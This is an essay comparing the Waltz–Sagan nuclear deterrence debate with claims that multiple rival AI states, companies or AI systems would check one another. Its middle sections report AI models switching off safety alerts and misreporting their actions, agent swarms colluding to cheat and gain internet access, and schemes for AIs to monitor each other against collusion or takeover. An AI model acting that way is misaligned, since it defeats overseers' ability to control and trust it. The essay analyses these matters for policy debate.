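# Balance of power among AI rivals and the problem of organizational failure

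## The Waltz–Sagan debate on nuclear stability

Some writers on advanced AI argue that a world with several strong AI powers is safer than a world with one, because rival states, companies or AI systems will check each other. Political scientists have debated a similar argument about nuclear weapons, which Scott Sagan seriously challenged. The AI argument may share the weakness he identified, or its proponents may have an answer that the nuclear optimists lacked.

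Both arguments draw on the idea of a balance of power, in which no actor is strong enough to dominate the rest because the others build up strength or combine against it. Scholars of international relations classify worlds by polarity, the number of leading powers. A unipolar world has one, a bipolar world two, and a multipolar world three or more. The Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union was bipolar, and for most of it each side could devastate the other with nuclear weapons, but they never fought a general war. People disagree about how much the weapons explain this, and whether other countries would behave as well if they had them.

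Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the optimistic answer. He belonged to the realist school, which explains the conduct of states chiefly by their competition with one another. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that a gradual spread of these weapons would be better than either no spread or a rapid one. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, responded with *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of nuclear accidents and near-accidents, and with an article the following year. He later reworked the article as *More Will Be Worse*, his side of a book-length debate with Waltz that was first published in 1995 and also titled *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*.

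### Waltz's argument from costs

Waltz begins with the fact that no government stands above states, so each state must look after its own security. How peaceful the world is depends on the means states have for protecting themselves. One means is defense, which involves building fortifications and mustering forces so strong that an attack looks hopeless. France built the Maginot Line, its chain of forts facing Germany, for that purpose. Another is deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening punishment that outweighs the gain. Waltz separates the two, which are often confused. A state with a purely deterrent force may be unable to stop an attack, but it can still credibly threaten a punishment that would more than cancel the attacker's gains.

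The warning is worth little if the attacker can destroy the weapons in the opening blow. Deterrence therefore needs a second-strike force, one that can still retaliate after an enemy has attacked it first. Given such forces, Waltz's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States must provide for their own security, and their rulers want to have a country left to rule.
2. A state with a second-strike force can devastate an attacker's cities without first defeating the attacker's army.
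3. No gain from a major attack is worth losses of that size.
4. Leaders can foresee those losses without close estimates of the opposing forces.
5. So even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter a major attack.
6. So nuclear states will avoid major war with each other, and new nuclear states will avoid it for the same reasons as the old ones.

Waltz's argument depends more than it may seem on the claim that leaders can easily foresee the damage nuclear weapons would do, because he thinks that most wars come from miscalculation. In 1853 and 1854 Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia and blundered into the Crimean War on scant information. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped to win, although both believed their forces were evenly matched. Japan in 1941 could hope for success against the United States only if a series of unlikely events occurred. Conventional weapons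 allow such hopes because defeat seems uncertain, distant and limited. With nuclear weapons, a government can badly misjudge whether it would lose two cities or ten and still correctly decide not to attack, since either loss is reason enough.

Even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack. Let G be what the attacker stands to gain, D the damage that retaliation would do, and p the chance of retaliation. The attack is not worth making if p × D is greater than G. If the damage is a thousand times the gain, any chance above one in a thousand is enough. Waltz does not use such a formula. He thinks that states hold back because they cannot know how much they would suffer, and that trying to calculate it misses the point.

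Strategists of the time worried that threats to retaliate were not credible, because a country that had already been bombed would invite more bombs by firing back. Waltz replies that the victim may well hesitate, but the attacker has to be sure of this beforehand and cannot be. Nor can it be sure that a strike meant to disarm an enemy will destroy every weapon. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Washington considered bombing the Soviet missiles there, the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90 percent of them but would not guarantee the rest.

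On this view, leaders need only be "sensitive to costs," a phrase Waltz borrows from the scholar Shai Feldman. Waltz points out that Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, then the stock examples of rulers whom nobody should trust with a bomb, both became cautious once punishment threatened their hold on power. He thinks that even Hitler, before 1939, would almost surely have avoided acts that put Germany at immediate risk of mass death. This position, known as rational deterrence theory, is that actors who are sensitive to costs will not start a war that could destroy them.

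Waltz hedged more than his reputation suggests. He granted that the use of nuclear weapons "is always possible," and he expected states to keep fighting where little was at stake. He thought a bipolar world was more peaceful than a multipolar one, but did not believe that a few small new arsenals would end the bipolar world of his time. He also wanted the weapons to spread slowly, so that states could learn to live with them. He was right about the pace. In *Waltz Responds*, a late exchange with Sagan, he counted nine nuclear states, whereas President Kennedy had speculated in 1963 that fifteen to twenty countries might have the weapons by 1975. Waltz's condition that the spread be slow matters when applying his argument to AI, which changes from month to month.

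Waltz's *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* rejected the belief that a failure of deterrence would mean Armageddon. In 1981 he had already predicted that a few warheads, carefully delivered, would sober everyone involved and lead them to de-escalate quickly. This is the least supported part of his case. No two nuclear states have ever exchanged warheads, so the prediction rests on his sense of how frightened people would behave.

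### Sagan's argument from organizations

Sagan mostly accepts Waltz's reasoning about what states stand to lose, but objects that it describes what a sensible state *should* do, while Waltz uses it to predict what real states *will* do. A president may want secure weapons and no accidents, but depends on radar crews, procurement offices and air staffs to bring that about. In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Sagan (2001) starts from the point that military organizations and civilian bureaucracies control the weapons, and that talk of "states" and "statesmen" hides this.

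Sagan draws on organization theory, the study of how routines, limited information and internal interests shape what large organizations do. Its central idea is bounded rationality. People in organizations try to act rationally, but they simplify because they can know, calculate and coordinate only so much.

Large organizations simplify their work in several ways. Units coordinate through standard operating procedures, so much of what an organization does follows from a rule rather than from anyone's judgment of the case at hand. Staff "satisfice" by taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Their training and past experience guide where they look for information. They also displace goals, fixing on a narrow measure of success and losing sight of its purpose. Sagan also cites the theorists James March and Herbert Simon, who observed that members of an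 organization come to treat its categories as features of the world.

Organizations also contain people who want different things. Sagan takes examples from the sociologist Charles Perrow, including the sales and production departments of a firm, and the prison staff who treat inmates and those who guard them. The same is true of armed forces, where weapon crews, their commanders, rival services and the general staff all have budgets, careers or autonomy to protect. A command that responds rationally to its own costs and gains may do the country no good. Sagan mentions an extreme example from early 1992, when a programmer at the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania reported a virus in the computer that ran the plant's safety systems. Investigators later concluded that he had put it there himself to earn a bonus for improving safety.

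Sagan's objection applies even when everyone involved is sane, competent and afraid of nuclear war. Psychological critics of deterrence make a different objection, that some leaders may lack the intelligence or emotional stability it demands. Waltz answers them with the examples of Amin and Qaddafi, and with a pointed remark about Westerners who look down on third-world peoples in the old imperial manner. That reply does not answer Sagan's objection, which applies to rich democracies as well. Sagan tests it first on the United States because, if a highly professional military under firm civilian control shows the problem, he expects worse where control is weaker. He has not always kept the two objections apart. In *Sagan Responds*, he makes the psychological objection himself when he cites Hitler as a leader who did not fear the consequences of war.

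Waltz had already given part of an answer in 1981, when he wrote that generals and admirals dislike uncertainty and that nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like. He added that officers may plan all sorts of attacks, but presidents will shy away from carrying them out. That is a fair point about choices that reach a president, but it is much weaker for the many things no president hears about, such as how closely a crew follows a safety rule on an ordinary night.

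Waltz could also have drawn on his general theory of international politics, which does not require states to be rational. In that theory, states copy those that do well, and those that do badly "fall by the wayside," much as firms do in a market. Sagan accepts that many nuclear states may behave sensibly, but he says that some will not, and that a nuclear state that falls by the wayside does so by using its weapons. A market can weed out bad management through bankruptcies because they are common and other firms survive them. Weeding out badly run nuclear states in the same way would involve nuclear wars, which would do far more harm.

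### What stable deterrence requires

Sagan makes the disagreement testable by listing what has to go right. Stable nuclear deterrence between two rivals has, on his account, three operational requirements:

1. No preventive war during the transition, while one side has nuclear weapons and the other is still building them.
2. Survivable forces on both sides, so that each could retaliate after a first strike.
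3. No accidental or unauthorized use of the weapons.

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Strategists distinguish it from a pre-emptive attack, which aims to weaken a strike that the attacker believes its rival is about to launch.

Waltz expects states to meet these requirements because they have good reason to. A preventive strike becomes dangerous as soon as the victim might have a few warheads, which are small and easy to hide and move. No government wants one of its weapons to go off by mistake and bring retaliation, and Waltz writes that new nuclear states "have every incentive" to take care.

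Sagan argues that the state has the incentive to keep deterrence stable, but it relies on military organizations to do the work. Officers whose training inclines them to see war as inevitable may prefer to fight it now. Services that prize missiles and aircraft are slow to spend money on the shelters that would protect them. Crews who expect to be blamed for an accident learn not to report it. Sagan also draws on Perrow's idea of the normal accident, which arises from the ordinary interaction of parts in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and leave little slack.

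The two men agree on more than their titles suggest. In 1981 Waltz set out his own list of requirements: part of a deterrent force must appear able to survive an attack and strike back, its survival must not depend on firing early at what may be a false alarm, and its weapons must not be open to accidental or unauthorized use. The list omits preventive war only because Waltz treats it separately. He and Sagan otherwise set nearly the same requirements, but they disagree about whether organizations will meet them if left to themselves. Sagan thinks American organizations often did not, and he considers civilian checks on the military critical to explaining why Cold War deterrence held.

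*Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the debate's second edition in The National Interest, argues that Sagan concedes too much, because if a nuclear world would be safe once every state managed its forces properly, then Waltz was right about the main point. This criticism is only partly fair. Sagan roughly accepts that proper management would make a nuclear world safe, but he doubts that states will achieve it. For instance, he concludes that if the United States tried to help new nuclear states run their arsenals safely, it would probably fail for organizational reasons, since their militaries would not want to expose their weaknesses to an outsider.

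The reviewer's own objection would stand even if every organization worked perfectly. Many wars lack the clear attacker and defender that Waltz imagines. In 1939 Hitler and Britain each wanted the other to back down over Poland, and war came because neither would. Two nuclear states in that position may each reason that the other is terrified and will surely give way. The dispute then becomes what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a contest in risk-taking, in which the side with the stronger nerves wins, so each has reason to look reckless.

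The missile crisis lends this some support. American leaders accepted the confrontation knowing that it could lead to general war. The reviewer thinks that without a settlement they would probably have invaded Cuba, even though they believed some of the missiles would be ready to fire by then. The invasion is hypothetical, and the crisis ended in a settlement, as Waltz would expect. But the American willingness to go that far is hard to reconcile with the claim that a slight risk of great damage reliably deters.

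### The uneven burden of proof

In *Kenneth Waltz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, called the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time.

This argument has some force, because small risks add up. If the chance of a nuclear war were one in a hundred each year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Over a long enough period, a war would become likely. Craig, in *Testing Organisation Man*, reads *The Limits of Safety* this way, as showing that accidents are likely to cause a nuclear war at some point.

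But "at some point" is a very weak claim. Given unlimited time, any steady risk above zero makes it true, whether the yearly chance is one in a hundred or one in a million, and whether the world has two nuclear states or twenty. An arrangement with fewer powers also has to go right every time, so someone choosing between arrangements needs to know how large the risk is under each.

Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make war rarer, and that for some countries the real alternative was a ruinous conventional arms race with a high risk of ending in fighting. A single accidental detonation would be horrific, but it would not refute that comparison. His bolder claims are easier to challenge. He put the probability of major war among nuclear states close to zero, and a single such war would be strong evidence against that. He also claimed that nuclear states had never fought one another, which the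 Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan contradicts.

The absence of nuclear war supports Waltz's case less than it seems to. If the risk were 1 in 100 a year, the world would still have had about a 46 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war in the 77 years since the first Soviet bomb test. At 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been about 93 percent, so the record favors the lower risk by only two to one. The record is stronger evidence against a risk as high as 1 in 20, which would have left about a 2 percent chance of getting this far. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the same risk every year, although 1962 was more dangerous than most. But it shows that a run of years without a rare event proves little about how likely the event is, which is why Sagan searched the archives for near misses, events that could have led to a disaster but did not.

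## How AI rivals are expected to check each other

People who expect AI rivals to check each other may mean states that deter one another from seizing dominance, companies whose competition prevents a monopoly, or AI systems that catch one another misbehaving. Waltz's reasoning about nuclear weapons fits states fairly well but fits companies and AI systems poorly, so Sagan's objection also applies differently to each.

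### States that deter one another

Strategists worry that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and two of them use deterrence to keep rival AI powers at peace. Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Baum and colleagues suggest that rival AI powers could coexist if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. The two proposals sit awkwardly together, because the sabotage that enforces MAIM is the very thing that Baum's threats would deter. MAIM is closer to the idea that rivalry prevents domination, and the argument for it runs roughly as follows:

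1. A state that got far enough ahead in AI could dominate the others.
2. Its rivals would notice the attempt before it succeeded.
3. They could wreck the project, or otherwise make the attempt cost more than it was worth.
4. The leading state knows this.
5. So no state makes the attempt, and several AI powers coexist.

### Companies that compete and defenders with good tools

The claim about companies goes back at least to the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. The founding statement, reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely." On the day of the announcement, the journalist Steven Levy published *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers* (2015), an interview with OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Musk said they would rather have many AIs than a few. Levy asked whether sharing the technology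 would also help a "Dr. Evil." Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors." He was more afraid of a single AI far more powerful than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or fell into the wrong hands.

The blogger Scott Alexander answered within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on Slate Star Codex. He imagined idealists in 1920 who feared that one country would monopolize the atomic bomb, so they invented one that anyone could build from Model T engine parts and mailed the plans to every household. Sharing the plans protected people from a monopoly, but anyone who assembled a bomb slightly wrong would blow up the hemisphere. Alexander thought that if everyone had the plans for advanced AI, the most careless developer would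 likewise set the pace of development. He granted that openness made sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it.

Events since then have supported OpenAI's founders more on speed than on control. Alexander's example of a dangerously sudden takeoff was an AI that was as smart as a cow on January 1 and had proved the Riemann hypothesis by February 1. AI did prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, but after years of visible progress at several competing companies. On control, according to Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its models had wrongly switched off safety alerts while helping to repair its systems, and had then misreported what they did.

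Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer who spent thirteen years at Microsoft, has recently made a fuller case for many AIs. Naam, in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, contrasts a "Singleton" world, where safety depends on the design of one supremely powerful AI, with a "Plural" world, where almost everyone has access to capable models. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, adds the economics. With a few steps filled in, his argument is:

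1. Concentrated power is the greatest danger from AI, whoever holds it.
2. Customers can switch cheaply from one AI model to another, so several companies can survive.
3. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, loosen the companies' hold further.
4. People who want to protect themselves far outnumber people who want to do harm.
5. Given comparable AI, the protectors can close weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them.
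6. So broad access prevents monopoly and keeps misuse within bounds.

The steps about monopoly do not depend on those about defense, so a person could accept that competition prevents a monopoly and still expect widespread misuse.

Naam doubts there will be a monopoly because language models lack the lock-in of operating systems. A business that wrote its software for Windows could not easily leave, but it can easily replace one language model with another. This is a good reason to expect competition on price but a weaker reason to expect equal power, since a company may keep its best model for its own use. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Altman blog on post AGI world* asked what use a cheap, friendly AI would be to its owner if someone else had a much stronger one and wanted the same resources. The commenter added that the AIs available to the public were already not the strongest.

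Vitalik Buterin and Dickens share Naam's fear of concentrated power but doubt that competition alone will disperse it. Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in his December 2025 essay "Balance of Power" that economies of scale now outpace the forces that used to counterbalance them. Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse* reports his remedies as mandatory diffusion of technology and "adversarial interoperability," which means building products that plug into a dominant company's product without its permission. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) observes that the most powerful person today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful, and that superintelligent AI could change this. Giving everyone a personal AI might preserve the balance, but he thinks that would take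 a deliberate, gradual process. He also warns that spreading AI widely raises the risk of catastrophe from competition, and he would prefer to pause frontier development altogether.

If Buterin and Dickens are right, someone has to enforce the balance, presumably a government or a group of them. That makes the argument less attractive to people who liked it because it seemed to need no authority. It also means relying again on organizations with staff, budgets and careers. Buterin gives some attention to power inside organizations, and ForkLog reports his example of Lido, a service that controls 24 percent of the currency staked to secure the Ethereum network. He considers Lido no threat because many independent operators run it. By this test, the number of AI companies matters less than whether a few executives control each one.

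Alexander now wants to keep open a "plan C," in which the AI companies that care most about safety race ahead, pause just before reaching dangerous superintelligence, and use their lead to make one system safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) objects that this amounts to a cruder nationalist plan to win the race, because each racer considers itself the good one. He argues that if everyone followed the rule, everyone would race. He has more sympathy for laboratories, in China and elsewhere, that release open-weight models. His objection is a reason not to trust a self-appointed winner, but it does not show that a world with many developers is safe.

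The other half of Naam's argument, about arming defenders, relies on what Waltz called defense rather than on deterrence. The attack fails because someone has already fixed the weakness, not because anyone threatens the attacker. Buterin calls for open protective technologies on similar grounds, and has compared the aim to living among mountains and rivers, which slow a conqueror down, instead of on an open steppe. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, has similarly argued that well-funded groups with good intentions could build AI systems specialized in taking down a hostile one.

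Altman gave some evidence for this in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an October 2026 interview with John Collison of the payments company Stripe. AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, and some of the flaws had apparently been there for about twenty years. Collison asked why it took so long. Altman said the models had been good at finding flaws for a while, but people "just hadn't really used them to go look at everything." The find supports Naam, since AI helped uncover flaws that people had long missed. An organization theorist would have predicted the delay, because the tool existed but nobody's routine included using it.

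Arming defenders works best against attacks whose damage stays local, because once someone finds a flaw, many organizations have to install the repair. If 10,000 of them run the faulty software and 99 percent act promptly, 100 are still exposed. That is tolerable for most computer crime, where the harm falls mainly on those 100 and their customers, but not for a harm that spreads from one victim to everyone. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* summarizes a speech in which Altman himself mentioned such a harm, warning that open-source biological models could help someone create a pathogen.

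Naam predicts accidents, misuse and unintended side effects from AI, as with the printing press and the internet, but thinks the gains will outweigh them. He puts the burden of proof on those who say that AI is different. One reader of *Two AI Futures to Choose From* replied that nobody would welcome a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That comparison overlooks how much more useful AI is for defense than a nerve agent is, but it does show that variety helps only if the things that vary offset each other's dangers.

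Asked what evidence would change his mind, Naam said he would need to believe that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk." Ordinary accidents would not meet this high bar, since he expects those anyway. The words "by itself" also exclude most of what worried Sagan. A warhead in a bunker poses little danger by itself, but Sagan studied what happens when tired crews, ambitious officers and complicated machinery surround it. Someone could agree with Naam that no model is yet that dangerous and still doubt that a dozen hurried companies can handle the models they have.

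### AI systems that expose one another

Altman's recent remarks have shifted from companies to the AIs themselves. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes him as preferring "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one AI with an IQ of a trillion. Altman reasons that society, for all its flaws, is robust because many people keep each other in check. He hopes that teams of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, will do the same. Parekh made a stronger claim in 2024, writing that in a world of billions of AIs, any one of them would be as unlikely to take over as any one human is now.

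The science-fiction writer David Brin tried to explain how this might work in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023). A person under attack from a brilliant, predatory lawyer hires another brilliant, predatory lawyer, and Brin wants people to set AIs against each other in the same way. Each AI would need a separate, registered identity, so that others could tell who had misbehaved and collect a reward for reporting it. On this view, fear does only part of the work. An AI with bad intentions may hold back because it expects exposure, but exposure also lets people stop the AIs that do not hold back. The reasoning is:

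1. There are many AI systems with different goals, and none can overpower the rest.
2. Some of them can recognize misconduct by another AI that people would miss.
3. They gain by reporting it and cannot count on the others to keep quiet.
4. Someone can act on the report in time.
5. So an AI that tries to seize power will probably fail, and may not try.

The AIs might collude instead of checking each other. In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that collusion is not inevitable among very capable AIs and that designers can make it hard. They can train the systems differently, give them different information, limit their memory and their contact with one another, and reward some for finding flaws in what others propose. Collusion would then succeed only if every critic able to expose it stayed silent.

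In Drexler's proposal, AIs perform tasks that people assign, and people choose which AIs see which information, so it is not really about a balance of power. Brin's AIs are more like citizens, with their own interests and a lasting reason to watch one another. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on competent designers who keep control of the arrangement, while Brin's depends on the AIs remaining roughly equal without anyone maintaining that equality.

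In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) gives three reasons to expect such equality rather than one AI pulling far ahead: added intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build, and the leading developers are close together. How much a lead matters depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every nine months, a developer with a six-month lead is about 1.6 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the developer 64 times as capable. Millidge expects a few weaker AIs to combine against the strongest, which could plausibly work with the smaller gap but would probably fail with the larger one.

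This is the oldest form of the balance-of-power argument, with AIs in place of kingdoms. Millidge also thinks that, apart from restraining each other, many AIs would give people the chance to learn from failures and correct them, whereas a single dominant AI would need the right goals at the first attempt. This is a benefit only if the failures are small enough to survive. He acknowledges that competition may weaken the values people hoped to give their AIs, and that the AIs may fail to coordinate. He thinks much also depends on whether cyberattack proves easier than defense and on how well AIs can manipulate information.

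The comparison with human society is weaker than its proponents suggest. A would-be dictator needs thousands of collaborators, any of whom may refuse or talk. An AI may be able to copy itself and work with the copies, so a trillion AIs might amount to far fewer independent parties. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of OpenAI's agents that coordinated over the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet. These agents came from one company, so the episode does not test Drexler's arrangement of differently trained systems with little contact, but it does count against the idea that numbers alone produce mutual restraint. Even AIs from different companies might share the same blind spots.

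In an episode of the podcast *Conversations with Zena, my AI Colleague*, guest Craig Kaplan recommends systems of many AI agents with shared rules and checks and balances. He draws on his work with collective-intelligence systems that outperformed elite Wall Street investors. Those results show that a group can reach better judgments than an expert, but they provide little evidence about whether members of the group will restrain one another when some of them want power.

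Altman, the best-known advocate of many AIs, evidently wants rules over them too, rather than rivalry alone. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that he described several possible futures to employees in October 2026. In one, an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would supervise AI developers. In another, the main laboratories would merge. In the last, one company would get so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. Huxiu adds that Altman preferred the international body and rejected the single winner, but told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for an agreement. A month later, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling for laboratories to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up in intelligence, according to *OpenAI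 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

### What carries over from nuclear deterrence

The argument about states borrows most from Waltz, but MAIM lacks the overwhelming punishment that made his case strong. Sabotage mainly denies a state the dominance it was seeking. Let G be the value of dominance, C the cost of a ruined project, and p the chance that sabotage succeeds. Attempting dominance is worthwhile if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × C. If dominance is worth a hundred times the project, sabotage has to succeed about 99 percent of the time to make the attempt not worthwhile. States could threaten something worse than sabotage, such as war, which would bring the calculation closer to Waltz's. But they would then be relying on the older form of deterrence, with the same risk of disaster.

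Waltz also assumed that leaders can foresee the damage without careful estimates. Hatz lists several differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and two weaken that assumption. AI is a general-purpose technology with wide civilian uses, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. A government that sees a rival's new data center may not know whether it is a bid for dominance or a business investment. Agencies have to make that judgment, attribute attacks correctly and control their own saboteurs, so Sagan's objection applies fully here.

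Market competition does not depend on deterrence, and it can prevent a monopoly even if every company is badly run. But customers can punish carelessness only after they notice it, so Sagan's reply to Waltz about failing states also applies to AI companies whose failures would harm everyone. The defensive argument involves no retaliation, so false alarms can't trigger it, but it depends on routine diligence in thousands of ordinary organizations.

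AIs exposing each other works like deterrence only where an AI holds back for fear of being caught. In this arrangement, organizational problems would come mainly from the people in charge. Naam would love to see the whole field "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs." A company would then have to let a competitor's product inspect its most valuable systems, and act on bad news. Companies have commercial secrets to protect and may refuse such help, as Sagan expected militaries to.

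The table separates competition from defense, since either could hold without the other.

| Version | What does the checking | Link to nuclear deterrence | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| States deter bids for dominance | Fear of sabotage or retaliation | Strong, though sabotage removes the prize more than it punishes | Rivals recognize a bid in time; a state that has fallen behind can still strike; the expected loss exceeds the prize; agencies make no mistaken or unauthorized attacks |
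| Companies and open models prevent monopoly | Market competition | None | Several developers stay near the frontier; customers can switch cheaply; public models stay close to the best private ones; everyone else can survive one developer's failure |
| Broad access arms defenders | Strong defense | None; Waltz treated defense as the alternative to deterrence | Defense is at least as easy as attack; organizations use the tools and install repairs; damage from a lapse stays local |
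| AI systems expose one another | Detection by other AIs | Partial, where fear of exposure prevents the act | No AI can overpower the rest; their goals and blind spots differ; they do not collude; reporting pays; people can understand a report and act on it in time |

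## Whether rivals balance, and whether more of them helps

Most of these arguments assume that when one power pulls ahead, the others will catch up or combine against it. Political scientists call both responses balancing. A state balances internally by building up its own strength, perhaps by raising a larger army or copying the leader's weapons, and externally by making alliances. An AI company that buys more chips to keep up with a competitor is doing something like internal balancing, and countries that joined to train a model together would be balancing externally.

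Rivals could balance each other and still end up at war, so it also matters whether adding powers makes the world safer.

### Two powers or several

In the 1981 paper where he welcomed new nuclear states, Waltz also explained why he preferred two great powers to several. With three or more, a friend may later become an enemy, so nobody can estimate the strength of each side with confidence. Dangers are also diffuse, and no particular state is responsible for dealing with a threat to everyone. With two, each knows who threatens it and who will have to respond.

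Two powers can also rely on internal balancing, which Waltz considered more dependable because governments misjudge coalitions more often than a single rival. In 1978 the Soviet Union accounted for over 90 percent of its alliance's military spending and the United States for about 60 percent of NATO's, so neither had to worry much about whether its allies would help.

Waltz credited the long peace after 1945 to two separate causes, bipolarity and nuclear weapons. His optimism about new nuclear states came from the weapons, not from the number of powers. A world of many AI powers would not be bipolar, so anyone who applies his argument to it has to show that AI frightens leaders as much as nuclear weapons do.

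Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, had taken the opposite view. Two powers have one relationship between them, but five have ten, and opponents on one issue may need each other on another. States outside a quarrel can also mediate. Deutsch and Singer further argued that a state with one rival can watch it constantly, while a state with four can give each only a quarter of its attention on average, which may be too little to sustain an arms race. Waltz concluded instead that a government watching four rivals is more likely to misjudge one. Deutsch and Singer thought a multipolar balance would eventually destroy itself too, though more slowly than a tight bipolar one, so their argument falls short of what people who want a permanent balance need. They valued the time that a slower collapse might provide.

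In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman tested the two theories against data on major powers from 1815 to 1965. He noted that "bipolar" can mean that two states hold most of the strength, or that states have sorted themselves into two hostile camps. In the twentieth century, wars were smaller when two states held most of the strength, but more likely when there were two camps. Only the result about strength also held in the nineteenth century. Major powers have fought too few wars for these correlations to be strong evidence, but they suggest that Waltz and his critics were each partly right, and that the number of AI powers matters less than how strength is distributed among them and whether the weaker ones have to pick a side.

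### How alliances fail

In a multipolar world, external balancing can fail because states do too little or too much. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) tried to explain which failure to expect.

States pass the buck when they leave the burden of stopping a threat to someone else. After Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. Some leaders in both countries hoped that Germany and Russia would contain each other or fight until one was defeated. In chain-ganging, a state follows a reckless ally into war because it depends on that ally for its own security. Germany followed Austria-Hungary in 1914 because the collapse of Austria-Hungary would have left it alone in the middle of Europe.

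Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to what leaders believed about attack and defense. If attackers have the advantage, an ally may fall within weeks, so its partners must join the war at once. If defenders have it, the ally can probably hold out, so its partners can wait. In their account, leaders were wrong both times, partly because of relations between soldiers and civilians and partly because of lessons they had drawn from earlier experience. Sagan's concern about organizations therefore applies to alliances as well as arsenals.

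AI could produce either failure. Governments that trust their cyberdefenses may each wait for another to confront the leader. A government that expects the leader to win quickly may instead back its own national company, even if the company behaves carelessly. There are already signs that governments depend on AI companies in this way. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, even as Anthropic's Claude model supported American military operations in Iran.

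### The historical record

Scholars developed balance-of-power theory mostly from the history of modern Europe, where every bid for lasting domination failed. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, therefore assembled eight case studies of other times and places, including Assyria and its neighbors, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China's Warring States, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and early modern East Asia. The editors counted an alliance or reform as balancing only if it was meant to check a state that might dominate the whole system. In these cases the outcome "over and over again" was hegemony, meaning that one state effectively controlled the foreign policy of others.

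The editors offer several reasons balancing fails. Each state would rather leave it to others, and some do better by joining the likely winner. Nobody knows early on which rising state is the real danger, so a coalition against the old hegemon may help a new one rise. The rising state can bribe its opponents or play them off against each other. Reforms that would strengthen a threatened state also hurt powerful people inside it, who resist them.

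The book's wider survey is less lopsided, with balanced and unbalanced outcomes about equally common across more than forty state systems over 7,500 years, according to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019). The article's most striking example is China, which was unified in 221 BC. China later broke apart several times, sometimes for centuries, before a new dynasty reunited it, so the article overstates its case in saying that China never again divided into competing states. But the example still shows that a balance can end in conquest and that unity can become the normal condition. Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject, concluded in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that the evidence contradicts strong versions of the theory, though a weak version might be consistent with it.

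This record is an uncertain guide to AI. Ancient empires grew by annexing land and people, but a nuclear-armed country can deter annexation. The survey also measured whether balances lasted, and the editors set aside whether balances bring peace. Still, the record undermines the assumption that rivals will automatically stop a leader.

The editors expect dominance to come more easily where a state can turn each conquest into further power. This explanation applies especially well to AI, because an AI that helps to build better AI would have a similar effect. The editors' work also suggests how dominance could last. Empires grew larger and more stable as rulers improved administration and communication, and capable AI could improve both. But a large technical lead does not supply legitimacy, common institutions or enough restraint to avoid overreaching, which the Oxford University Press article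 argues lasting dominance has also required.

### How far apart the AI leaders are

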